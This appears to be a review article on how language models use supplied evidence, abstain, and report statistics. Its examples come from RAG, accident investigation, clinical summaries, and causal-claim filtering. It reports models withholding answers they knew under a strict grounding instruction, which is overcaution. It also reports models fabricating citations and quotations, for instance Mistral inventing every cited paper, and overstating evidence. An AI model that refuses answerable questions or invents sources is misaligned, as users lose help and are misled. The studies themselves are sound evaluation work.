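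Models can abstain very reliably in easy cases. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model instructed to answer only from the supplied text abstained in all 147 runs when given three true but off-topic passages. The same instruction also made it withhold answers it knew when ordinary search results lacked them. Without documents, the model correctly answered that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but when the search returned the wrong passages, it replied that it had too little information. Overall, it was about six percentage points more accurate with no documents than with search results. However, the prompt without documents necessarily had different instructions, and the questions were about famous people and things, which favours answering from memory.

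A misleading passage can lead models to answer when they should abstain. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models on the same questions with different kinds of supplied text and explicit instructions to abstain when necessary. When the answer was missing from the text, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When the text included a fluent passage supporting a wrong answer, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3%, depending on the model and the question set. Of these answers, 63% repeated the false name the researchers had planted, and 3% were correct.

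Adding text can therefore make models both answer more often and make more errors. But a model that repeats a false passage has arguably followed its instructions, since the passage supports its answer. A careful human with no other information might give the same answer. Telling a model to rely on the supplied documents does not protect against errors in those documents, so developers have to control the quality of the collection separately.

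The search method also affects how easily a model can tell that evidence is missing. Many systems search for passages with a similar meaning, which returns the nearest matches even if none is relevant. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) compared this method with a logical search, in which the model combines exact words and logical conditions. The researchers removed the passages containing the answers from three collections, chose 400 affected questions for each, and let the model search repeatedly. With the logical search, refusals rose from 76.7% to 82.8%, and unsupported wrong answers fell from 12.8% to 8.3%. The remaining answers (about 10% and 9%) were correct despite the missing evidence. The researchers suggest that repeated failures of an exact search are a clearer sign of missing evidence than a list of loosely related passages.

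This also explains why a gate is weak if it checks only whether the search returned something. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) examined commercial question-answering products. In one, 89% of abstentions on ordinary questions occurred when the search had returned no sources. Most wrong answers, however, came with sources attached, because the search had found text that didn't settle the question and the model answered anyway. The liver-injury gate was stricter because it counted only records that its software had classed as direct evidence.

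Larger models are not reliably better at this. *Sufficient Context* (2024) examined whether the supplied text is enough to infer the answer. According to a summary by Pavlíček and colleagues, large models tended to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when the text was insufficient, while small models often abstained or erred even when it was sufficient. In the fact-checking experiment, however, the larger model was more reluctant to answer, so the effect of size evidently depends on the models and the task.

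### Training models to leave a case open

Official accident reports often conclude that there isn't enough evidence to name a cause. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, used such reports to test whether models can learn to withhold a conclusion when the evidence is insufficient. The model sees a short description of the case and a list of evidence items with neutral titles, and requests items over several turns. It then either closes the case by naming a cause or leaves it open and states what evidence is missing.

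In one case, a small plane failed to climb and hit trees. A later test found a weak engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of power for undetermined reasons. An untrained model with 9 billion parameters attributed the crash to engine failure and closed the case. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the cause could not be determined, but also closed the case.

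The researchers trained the small model on 545 example investigations written by GPT-6 Sol. They then trained a second version further with reinforcement learning. Apart from small penalties for faulty formatting, the reward depended only on whether the model made the right decision to close or not. The first four rows of the table cover 64 test cases, of which 23 had an official cause and 41 did not. "Overstated" means the answer presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it.

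| | Untrained | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Trained on examples | Then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed cases with an official cause | 81.2% | 100% | 44.9% | 81.2% |
| Left undetermined cases open | 18.7% | 58.5% | 93.5% | 85.4% |
| Overstated the evidence | 97% | 91% | 35% | 38% |
| Named the right cause without overstating | 3% | 9% | 43% | 36% |
| Closed after losing unrelated evidence | 92.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 76.8% |
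| Closed after losing the supporting evidence | 87.0% | 92.8% | 26.1% | 60.9% |

Correct decisions alone don't prove that a model used the evidence. Most aviation and vehicle-defect cases in the collection ended without a cause, while most cases from the transport and chemical-safety boards ended with one. A rule based only on a case's source averages 83.0% over the two kinds of decision, almost the same as the best trained model (83.3%).

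The last two rows address this problem. For 23 cases with an official cause, Bi and colleagues removed either the evidence behind the conclusion or the same number of other items, so the source of the case and the amount of evidence stayed the same. The model trained on examples closed half as many cases without the supporting evidence. The untrained model and Gemini hardly changed, and still closed about nine in ten. This is better evidence of grounding than following a count, although 23 cases are too few to measure the effect precisely.

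After training on examples, the model closed fewer than half of the cases it should have closed, and it named specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open. Reinforcement learning got the model to close most of the cases it had been missing, but made its decisions depend less on the evidence. A version that was also rewarded for the judged quality of its answers almost stopped closing cases. A model trained without examples of open cases never left an undetermined case open.

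The overstatement rates depend on the judge. GPT-6 Sol wrote the training examples and also judged the answers in the table. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers, the rate was 55% for Gemini and 11% for the model trained on examples. Bi and colleagues also found a lower rate for the trained model with a third judge, so the improvement seems real, though its size is uncertain.

### Withholding parts of a clinical summary

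*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that flags individual sentences in a summary for a clinician to check, so the summary doesn't have to be accepted or rejected as a whole. The method uses attention weights, which determine how much each part of the earlier text contributes when a model computes the next token.

For every token of the summary, the software averages the weights over all layers and components of the model. It then adds up the weights within each sentence of the source and keeps the largest total:

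token score = largest total attention to any single source sentence

A summary sentence's score combines its tokens' scores, for example by averaging them. A high score means the model drew mainly on one place in the source, and a low score means its attention was spread out. In one example, the lowest-scoring sentence was a false claim that a doctor had emphasised the need for further investigation.

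Yan and colleagues tested two models on conversations between doctors and patients and on chest X-ray reports. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the source fully supported each sentence. It judged 61.7% of sentences from HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model with medical training, to be fully supported. Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of sentences raised the share to 72.6% of those remaining, and withholding 60% raised it to 80.4%.

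Out of every 100 sentences, the 20% filter withheld about 16 that lacked full support and 4 that had it. This is a good ratio, but about 22 of the 80 sentences still shown also lacked full support. A clinician who checked only the withheld sentences would miss more problems than the filter caught.

The results were less regular for the second model, Qwen3-8B. Its share of supported sentences rose only from 62.2% to between 64% and 65% when the filter withheld a moderate number of sentences. When the filter kept fewer than 20% of sentences, the share fell below 62.2%, so some of the highest-scoring sentences were among the least reliable. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to medical training, but the models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't establish this.

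A simpler method that measures the similarity between each summary sentence and the source did about as well as the attention method for HuatuoGPT and better for Qwen3-8B. The attention method's main advantage is that it needs no extra model. The researchers chose the best way of combining token scores for each model after seeing the results, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Concentrated attention also doesn't guarantee that the source supports the summary, since a model can attend to the right sentence and still summarize it incorrectly.

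### Sorting abstracts on Alzheimer's disease

Restricting a model to one short document and a few labels makes its task easier to check. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, had GPT-4.1 read 2,330 PubMed abstracts about existing drugs and Alzheimer's disease. The model labelled the evidence for the drug in each abstract as positive, neutral or negative, under instructions to use only the text provided.

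Experts checked 50 randomly chosen labels and agreed with 41 (82%). According to the results section, all nine disagreements were cautious, because the model chose "neutral" where the experts saw weak positive evidence. That section reports no fabricated positive findings. According to the discussion section, however, the model sometimes chose "negative" when an abstract mentioned the drug and the disease without stating any relationship between them. Such a label is also an unsupported assertion, even if it doesn't create false hope for a drug.

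Li and colleagues credit the instruction to use only the supplied text, but they didn't run the same task without it, so the audit can't show how much the instruction helped. The model's labels for memantine, an established Alzheimer's drug, do suggest that it relied on the abstracts. It labelled 77% of them as neutral, including some that dealt only with topics such as the drug's chemical synthesis. No fabrications were found in 50 abstracts, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would mean about 135 cases in the full set.

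A conclusion can be weak even when each label behind it is correct. The system classed the cancer drug carmustine as "potentially therapeutic" for Alzheimer's based on two abstracts, one positive and one neutral. Two clinicians later scored the shortlisted drugs and put carmustine in the lowest group, whose average scores ranged from 3.5 to 6.5 out of 16.

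## Supplying statistical results and associations

Statistics can serve as evidence for a language model in several ways. The model may have to report results that other software has calculated. Software may use associations between diseases to decide which claims to give the model. The prompt may also include background figures, such as how common a disease is, to help the model judge a case. In each use, the model can draw an unsupported conclusion from a correct number.

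### Fixing claims before the model writes

A model that turns a table of results into prose can change a number, reverse the direction of an effect or state a tentative finding too strongly. It can also report a correct number and leave out the result that qualifies it. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, propose claim-locked reporting, which settles what a report may claim before the model writes anything:

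1. Ordinary statistical software analyses the data and stores the results in a structured record.
2. A "claim builder" turns the record into a list of claims. Each claim has its numbers, its direction and a pointer to the result behind it. If the pointer leads nowhere, the software doesn't create the claim.
3. A "risk auditor" checks each claim for known problems, such as circular reasoning.
4. A "policy controller" lowers the permitted strength of risky claims or bans them. It can never raise the strength.
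5. Software inserts the numbers and direction labels into the report, and the language model writes only the linking sentences.

Constrained decoding could force a report into a valid layout, but it would not determine which of two genuine results belongs there.

Fan and colleagues illustrate the method with brain scans of 248 people with obesity and 180 people of normal weight. They measured how closely activity rose and fell together in each pair of 246 brain regions, giving 30,135 possible connections. Of these, 10,041 (a third) differed significantly between the two groups. After the researchers adjusted for body mass index, only 8 did.

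The fall is so large because body mass index also defines the groups, with normal weight below 25 and obesity at 30 or above. Once the analysis adjusts for each person's exact index, the group label adds almost no information. The figure of 10,041 is correct, but it doesn't support the claim that obesity has an effect independent of body mass index. The figure of 8 doesn't show that obesity is unrelated to brain activity either, because the analysis has already adjusted for the measure that defines obesity here.

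A model that writes freely could report the 10,041 connections and leave out the other number. The claim-locked version puts both numbers in a single claim, with the direction "absorbed after BMI adjustment", the permitted strength "cautious", and a list of forbidden phrases that includes "independent obesity effect". Software inserts the numbers, but the model is only instructed to avoid the forbidden phrases, so it could still use them.

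### Comparison with prompts, retrieval and templates

Fan and colleagues compared seven methods that all received the same statistical record. The closest rival was a template method, in which the model chooses the values and software inserts them into fixed sentences. Two models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote 20 brain-imaging reports and 800 short summaries of clinical trials with each method.

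The researchers measured repeatability by comparing reports that the same method produced from the same results. They divided the number of figures that appeared in both reports by the number that appeared in either. If one report gives 10,041 and 8 and another gives only 10,041, the overlap is 50%. The table also shows how many sentences per report used strong terms such as "causal" or "robust" without qualifying them, and how often trial summaries reversed the direction of the result.

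| Method | Overlap, brain reports | Overly strong sentences, brain reports | Overlap, trial summaries | Reversed direction, trial summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 32.3% | 2.95 | 74.7% | 12.0% |
| Instruction to be faithful | 26.0% | 1.95 | 85.9% | 8.9% |
| Fixed layout | 22.0% | 1.85 | 90.0% | 11.2% |
| Retrieved evidence blocks | 24.1% | 1.50 | 73.2% | 5.6% |
| Second pass to correct errors | 15.2% | 2.75 | 74.8% | 10.1% |
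| Template filled by the model | 61.1% | 2.25 | 79.5% | 14.3% |
| Claim-locked | 98.5% | 0.75 | 100% | 0% |

Claim-locked reports were by far the most repeatable, as expected when software inserts the numbers. Comparing them with the template is more informative, because there software also writes out the numbers but the model picks them. The difference for brain reports was 37.4 percentage points, with a wide 95% confidence interval (15 to 60) because there were so few reports.

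In further tests, overlap in the brain reports was 85.0% when the claims were fixed in advance but the model wrote the numbers, and 98.0% when software inserted the numbers. The risk auditor and policy controller hardly affected overlap, but they cut overly strong sentences from 1.40 per report to 0.75 with the full method.

### What the human audits found

The figures for reversed directions come from a reviewer who read 120 trial summaries per method without knowing which method produced them. The figures exclude summaries whose direction was unclear, including four claim-locked ones. A second reviewer checked 50 summaries and agreed on 49.

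Claim-locked summaries had no reversals largely because the method copies a direction label that human annotators had already assigned to each trial. It would also copy a wrong label. Still, the other methods received the same record and reversed 6% to 14% of the results. The test left out trials that found no significant difference, so it can't show whether claim-locking stops a model from presenting such a result as a benefit.

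In another audit, four reviewers counted problems in excerpts from the brain reports. They found an average of 2.55 overly strong statements with free writing, 1.85 with the template and 0.60 with claim-locking. For unsupported content, the averages were 1.65, 2.33 and 0.53, so the template did worse than free writing. The reviewers were authors of the paper or members of the research team, but they didn't know which method they were judging.

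The researchers also read the trial summaries in which software had flagged a number as missing from the evidence. They found no invented statistical results among the flagged numbers in claim-locked summaries, compared with 20 in template summaries and 47 in free writing. Most of the other flags were harmless mismatches, such as details from outside the supplied passage. Counting flags alone would have wrongly favoured the template, which had 89 flags compared with 181 for claim-locked summaries.

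### Why repeatability is not correctness

An analysis error that enters the record will appear in every report. If the brain study had never adjusted for body mass index, claim-locking would have presented the 10,041 connections just as consistently. Fan and colleagues therefore treat variation between reports as evidence that the model is still choosing the content, but they do not treat agreement as evidence that the reports are correct.

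Apart from claim-locking, the fixed layout had the highest overlap in the trial summaries (90.0%), but 11.2% of its summaries reversed the result. Retrieval had the lowest overlap and the fewest reversals. The overlap score compares only numbers, so "rose from 2.77 to 5.76" and "fell from 5.76 to 2.77" would count as a perfect match. FActScore, an automatic measure of whether the source supports each fact, also gave a perfect score to a summary that reversed a trial's result but used numbers from the source.

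A model's choice of words can also be repeatable but poorly matched to the numbers. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates for events such as floods or cancer and asked them to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was. GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrases for the same input. Its likelihood phrases tracked the numbers well, scoring 0.96 out of 1, but its uncertainty phrases scored only 0.37.

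No model improved when the researchers supplied the exact summary statistics instead of the 100 estimates. The uncertainty score is rather harsh because it penalises models for leaving some phrases unused, even though the most uncertain sets had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, which hardly justifies the phrase "completely uncertain". When the researchers scored the phrases against the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4 reached 0.57.

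### Explaining sample size in sentencing statistics

California's Racial Justice Act lets defendants challenge a sentence with statistical evidence of racial disparities. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes a tool that calculates such statistics from 95,000 prison records and has GPT-5-mini explain them. The model receives the results of three statistical methods with their confidence intervals, p-values and sample sizes, so it doesn't have to calculate anything.

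In one comparison of Black and white people, the odds ratio for drug crimes was 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 2.38. The interval was too wide to show which group had the higher odds, although the ratio alone suggests that the outcome was less common among Black people. A useful report has to explain this kind of uncertainty to a lawyer.

Human evaluators and GPT-5-mini itself scored 30 reports from 0 to 1.

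| What the report had to explain | Model's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| P-values | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Confidence interval of the odds ratio | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Differences between statistical methods | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sample size behind the odds ratio | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Overall | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The model often stated how many people were in each group without explaining how small or unbalanced groups affect the reliability of the result. Part of the low score may come from the marking scheme, which set 60–40 as the most uneven acceptable split. Unequal groups can still give a precise estimate if both are large.

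The reports scored a perfect 1.00 for attributing disparities to systemic factors rather than inherent criminal behaviour. The prompt had told the model to do this, so the score mainly shows that the model followed the instruction. An odds ratio by itself doesn't establish either explanation.

Komarla, who founded the organisation behind the tool, argues that templates would be impractical because 14 yes/no conditions produce 16,384 combinations. But a system could assemble each report from separate sentences, and would need only 28 of them, two for each condition. For example, a rule could add a fixed warning to every result from a small group, much as claim-locking fixes the permitted strength of a claim. Komarla did not test such a system.

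### Associations as a filter for causal claims

Statistics can also determine which claims a model gets to see. In *Trust the Edge, Doubt the Arrow* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a small language model read 328,839 hospital discharge summaries and extracted statements that one condition had caused another. The researchers kept pairs that occurred in at least two notes and matched the wording to standard medical concepts. They then used diagnosis codes to check whether the two conditions occurred together more often than chance would predict. Their measure was lift:

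lift = P(B | A) / P(B)

P(B) is the share of all hospital admissions with condition B, and P(B | A) is the share of admissions with condition A that also have B. A lift of 1 means that B is as common among admissions with A as among all admissions. The extracted claim that chest pain causes abdominal pain had a lift of about 1. Both symptoms are common, so they often appear in the same note without being related.

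The claim that alcoholic cirrhosis causes hepatic encephalopathy, brain dysfunction due to liver disease, had a lift of 65, meaning that encephalopathy was 65 times as common among admissions with alcoholic cirrhosis as among all admissions. If 0.4% of all admissions involved encephalopathy, 26% of those with alcoholic cirrhosis would. Lan and colleagues kept 2,047 claims that had a lift above 1 and enough cases with both conditions.

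A high lift doesn't show that A causes B, because a third factor may cause both. Tobacco-stained fingers and lung cancer would have a high lift, since smoking leads to both, but cleaning the fingers would not prevent cancer. Lift can't show direction either, as a rearranged formula makes clear:

lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

Swapping A and B leaves the result unchanged. The value of 65 would therefore fit the claim that encephalopathy causes cirrhosis equally well.

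### Why the order of diagnoses does not settle direction

Lan and colleagues tested whether the dates of diagnosis codes could supply the missing direction, since a cause should come before its effect. They used SemMedDB, a database of relationships that software has extracted from medical papers, as a reference. Coding order gave a direction for 686 of the claims that SemMedDB covered and agreed with the database on 54.2% of them, where chance would give 50%. The language model that had read the notes agreed on 69.4% of the same claims. In an older release of the hospital data, agreement for coding order was lower, at 50.9%.

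A diagnosis code shows when a hospital recorded a condition, which may be long after it began. A patient may have cirrhosis for years and receive the code only when a complication leads to an admission. SemMedDB also contains many errors, so these percentages measure agreement with the literature database rather than the share of correct directions. The language model's directions are uncertain too, since they conflicted with SemMedDB on about a quarter of all 4,943 claims it covered.

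### Demoting claims that fail a causal screen

Lan and colleagues then built a stricter check, which they call a causal screen. It starts with patients who have not yet had the supposed effect and tests whether the effect later appears more often in those with the supposed cause than in those without it, after adjusting for age, sex and other illnesses. It then repeats the comparison with outcomes that the cause is not supposed to affect, to estimate how large a difference bias alone might produce.

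The researchers used the screen to help a 7-billion-parameter model answer 932 questions about causes and effects in patients whose notes had not contributed to the collection of claims. For each question, software retrieved up to 12 claims with the highest lift, then moved those that had failed the screen to the end of the list without removing any.

| | Unsupported answers | Correct answers | Correct answer on the list |
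|---|---|---|---|
| Claims without the lift filter | 16.8% | 27.3% | 72.3% |
| Claims filtered by lift | 17.3% | 35.7% | 86.3% |
| Same claims, failed ones demoted | 6.1% | 37.2% | 86.3% |

Demotion reduced unsupported answers by about 104 but increased correct answers by only about 14, and the rise in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Lift filtering raised accuracy more but didn't reduce unsupported answers. Part of its gain comes from the test, because a reference answer had to have a lift of at least 2.

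"Unsupported" here means only that the answer did not appear in the retrieved evidence. Claims that failed the screen stayed on the list, so an answer based on one of them still counted as supported. The fall to 6.1% therefore shows that the model kept to the list more often, but not that its answers had better causal support.

A true claim can fail the screen because the evidence for an increased risk may not be strong enough when few patients have the outcome. Of the list entries, 48.7% failed, and another 32.7% went untested, mostly because there was too little data. Deleting the failed claims would have treated weak evidence for a cause as evidence against it. Demoting them to the end of the list avoids this, but the model may still choose a poorly supported claim from there.

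### Base rates and feature weights in the prompt

A base rate is the share of a population that has a condition, and it strongly affects what a test result means:

P(disease | positive test) = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. If both are 90%, a positive result means an 8% chance of disease when the base rate is 1% and a 69% chance when it is 20%. Neither figure justifies a definite diagnosis, but without the base rate, a model can't determine which probability applies.

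Language models' own probability estimates can be very inaccurate. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), the median estimate of the probability of pneumonia before testing was 72% for a language model and 80% for 553 clinicians, compared with a reference range of 25% to 42%. Supplying the correct figure therefore seems worthwhile, but few controlled experiments have tested a model on the same clinical cases with and without such statistics.

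The closest test of supplying base rates described them in words. *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* (Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 322 cases from a radiology journal's quiz, asking for the three most likely diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was among the three in 64.9% of cases when the prompt gave no context, 70.2% when it explained that the cases came from a quiz that favours rare diseases, and 59.9% when it placed the patient in a primary-care clinic.

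The model evidently adjusted its answers to the population described, so a base rate from the wrong population can do harm. However, the quiz prompt also told the model to aim for correct answers, and the clinic prompt gave it the role of an experienced family doctor, which may have contributed to the differences. For the single most likely diagnosis, the benefit of the quiz context was small (57.8% to 60.2%) and not statistically significant. The results don't show what a model would do with an actual prevalence figure, or whether it would abstain more appropriately.

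Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, ran a more direct test with feature weights. They compared Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, with XGBoost, a conventional prediction program, at predicting acute kidney injury in 300 hospital records. In some prompts, they listed the five patient details that most influenced XGBoost's prediction, with the size and direction of each influence.

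| | Accuracy without weights | Accuracy with weights | Stated confidence without → with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solved examples | 49.0% | 52.0% | 0.856 → 0.856 |
| Four solved examples | 68.3% | 75.3% | 0.937 → 0.939 |

Without examples or weights, the language model identified none of the patients with kidney injury. Adding the weights changed its explanations much more than its predictions. It now almost always agreed with XGBoost on whether the details they both named raised or lowered the risk, but its accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points. Dasula and colleagues call this "shallow adoption", since the model could repeat the supplied reasons without using them to reach a better conclusion.

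The weights helped more alongside solved examples, but the model's confidence still didn't reflect the improvement. The language model also remained less accurate than XGBoost, which had supplied the weights and was right for 82.3% of the patients on its own. Feature weights explain only how XGBoost reached its prediction. They don't show that the listed details caused the kidney injury or that the prediction is correct.

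### Asking models to supply or check the evidence

A model may invent evidence if it isn't given any. Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, asked eight models whether the literature supported 17 medical claims, such as "diabetes causes renal disease". Clinicians had judged 11 of the claims valid and six invalid. If a model answered yes, it had to supply three papers with their exact titles, links, abstracts and supporting quotations.

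Most models accepted all 11 valid claims, but none rejected more than three of the six invalid ones. A program that always answered yes would have been right on 11 of the 17 claims, and the models were right on 9 to 14. Their papers were much less reliable than their verdicts:

| | Correct verdicts (of 17) | Papers that exist | Papers that support the claim | Exact supporting quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
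| Mistral | 12 | 0 of 46 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 17 of 46 | 9 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 26 of 48 | 18 | 1 |
| Gemini Pro | 12 | 28 of 48 | 21 | 1 |

Mistral and Gemini Pro gave the same number of correct verdicts, but every paper Mistral cited was invented. A correct verdict is therefore little indication that the evidence offered for it is sound. The prompt probably encouraged invention, because it described the models' task as providing evidence for the claim and gave them no alternative if they couldn't recall an exact quotation. The models are also old, and several had no search tool.

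In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on checking evidence. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 judged each answer option for 1,000 medical questions separately as true, false or unknown. Without supplied evidence, GPT-5.5 chose "unknown" for 2.1% of the options and DeepSeek-R1 for 0.3%, although about 10% and 16% of their true or false verdicts, respectively, were wrong.

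When the models were given reasoning based on a database of medical facts, abstentions rose to 3.2% and 3.6%, and errors among definite verdicts fell to 4% and 6%. However, that reasoning was built from questions paired with their correct answers, so it may have pointed the models to the right option.

The researchers also tested abstention as a trigger for a search. The model first wrote its own reasoning about all the options, then judged each option against that reasoning. If it marked any option "unknown", software looked up SNOMED CT definitions for that option and the model judged the whole question again. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.2%. In a separate test on 100 questions, judging again without the definitions raised accuracy only from 91.8% to 92.0%.

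Ranjan and colleagues conclude that the definitions produced the gain, but their figures leave this uncertain. GPT-5.5 had labelled 95 options "unknown" and got 64 of them right in the second round, while the overall gain was about 168 options. More than 100 of the corrections must therefore have been to options it had already labelled true or false, for which the software supplied no definitions. The published prompt for the second round also included an instruction to compare the options and the extra information that exactly one was true.

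The first-round prompt may also have kept abstentions low, because it defined "false" as contradicted or not supported by the reasoning. A model that followed this definition would often call an option false when the reasoning did not settle whether it was true.

The reported results for DeepSeek-R1 are inconsistent with the described procedure. Its 14 abstentions could have led to rechecking at most 56 options, but the reported rise from 91.1% to 93.4% would require a net correction of about 92 options.
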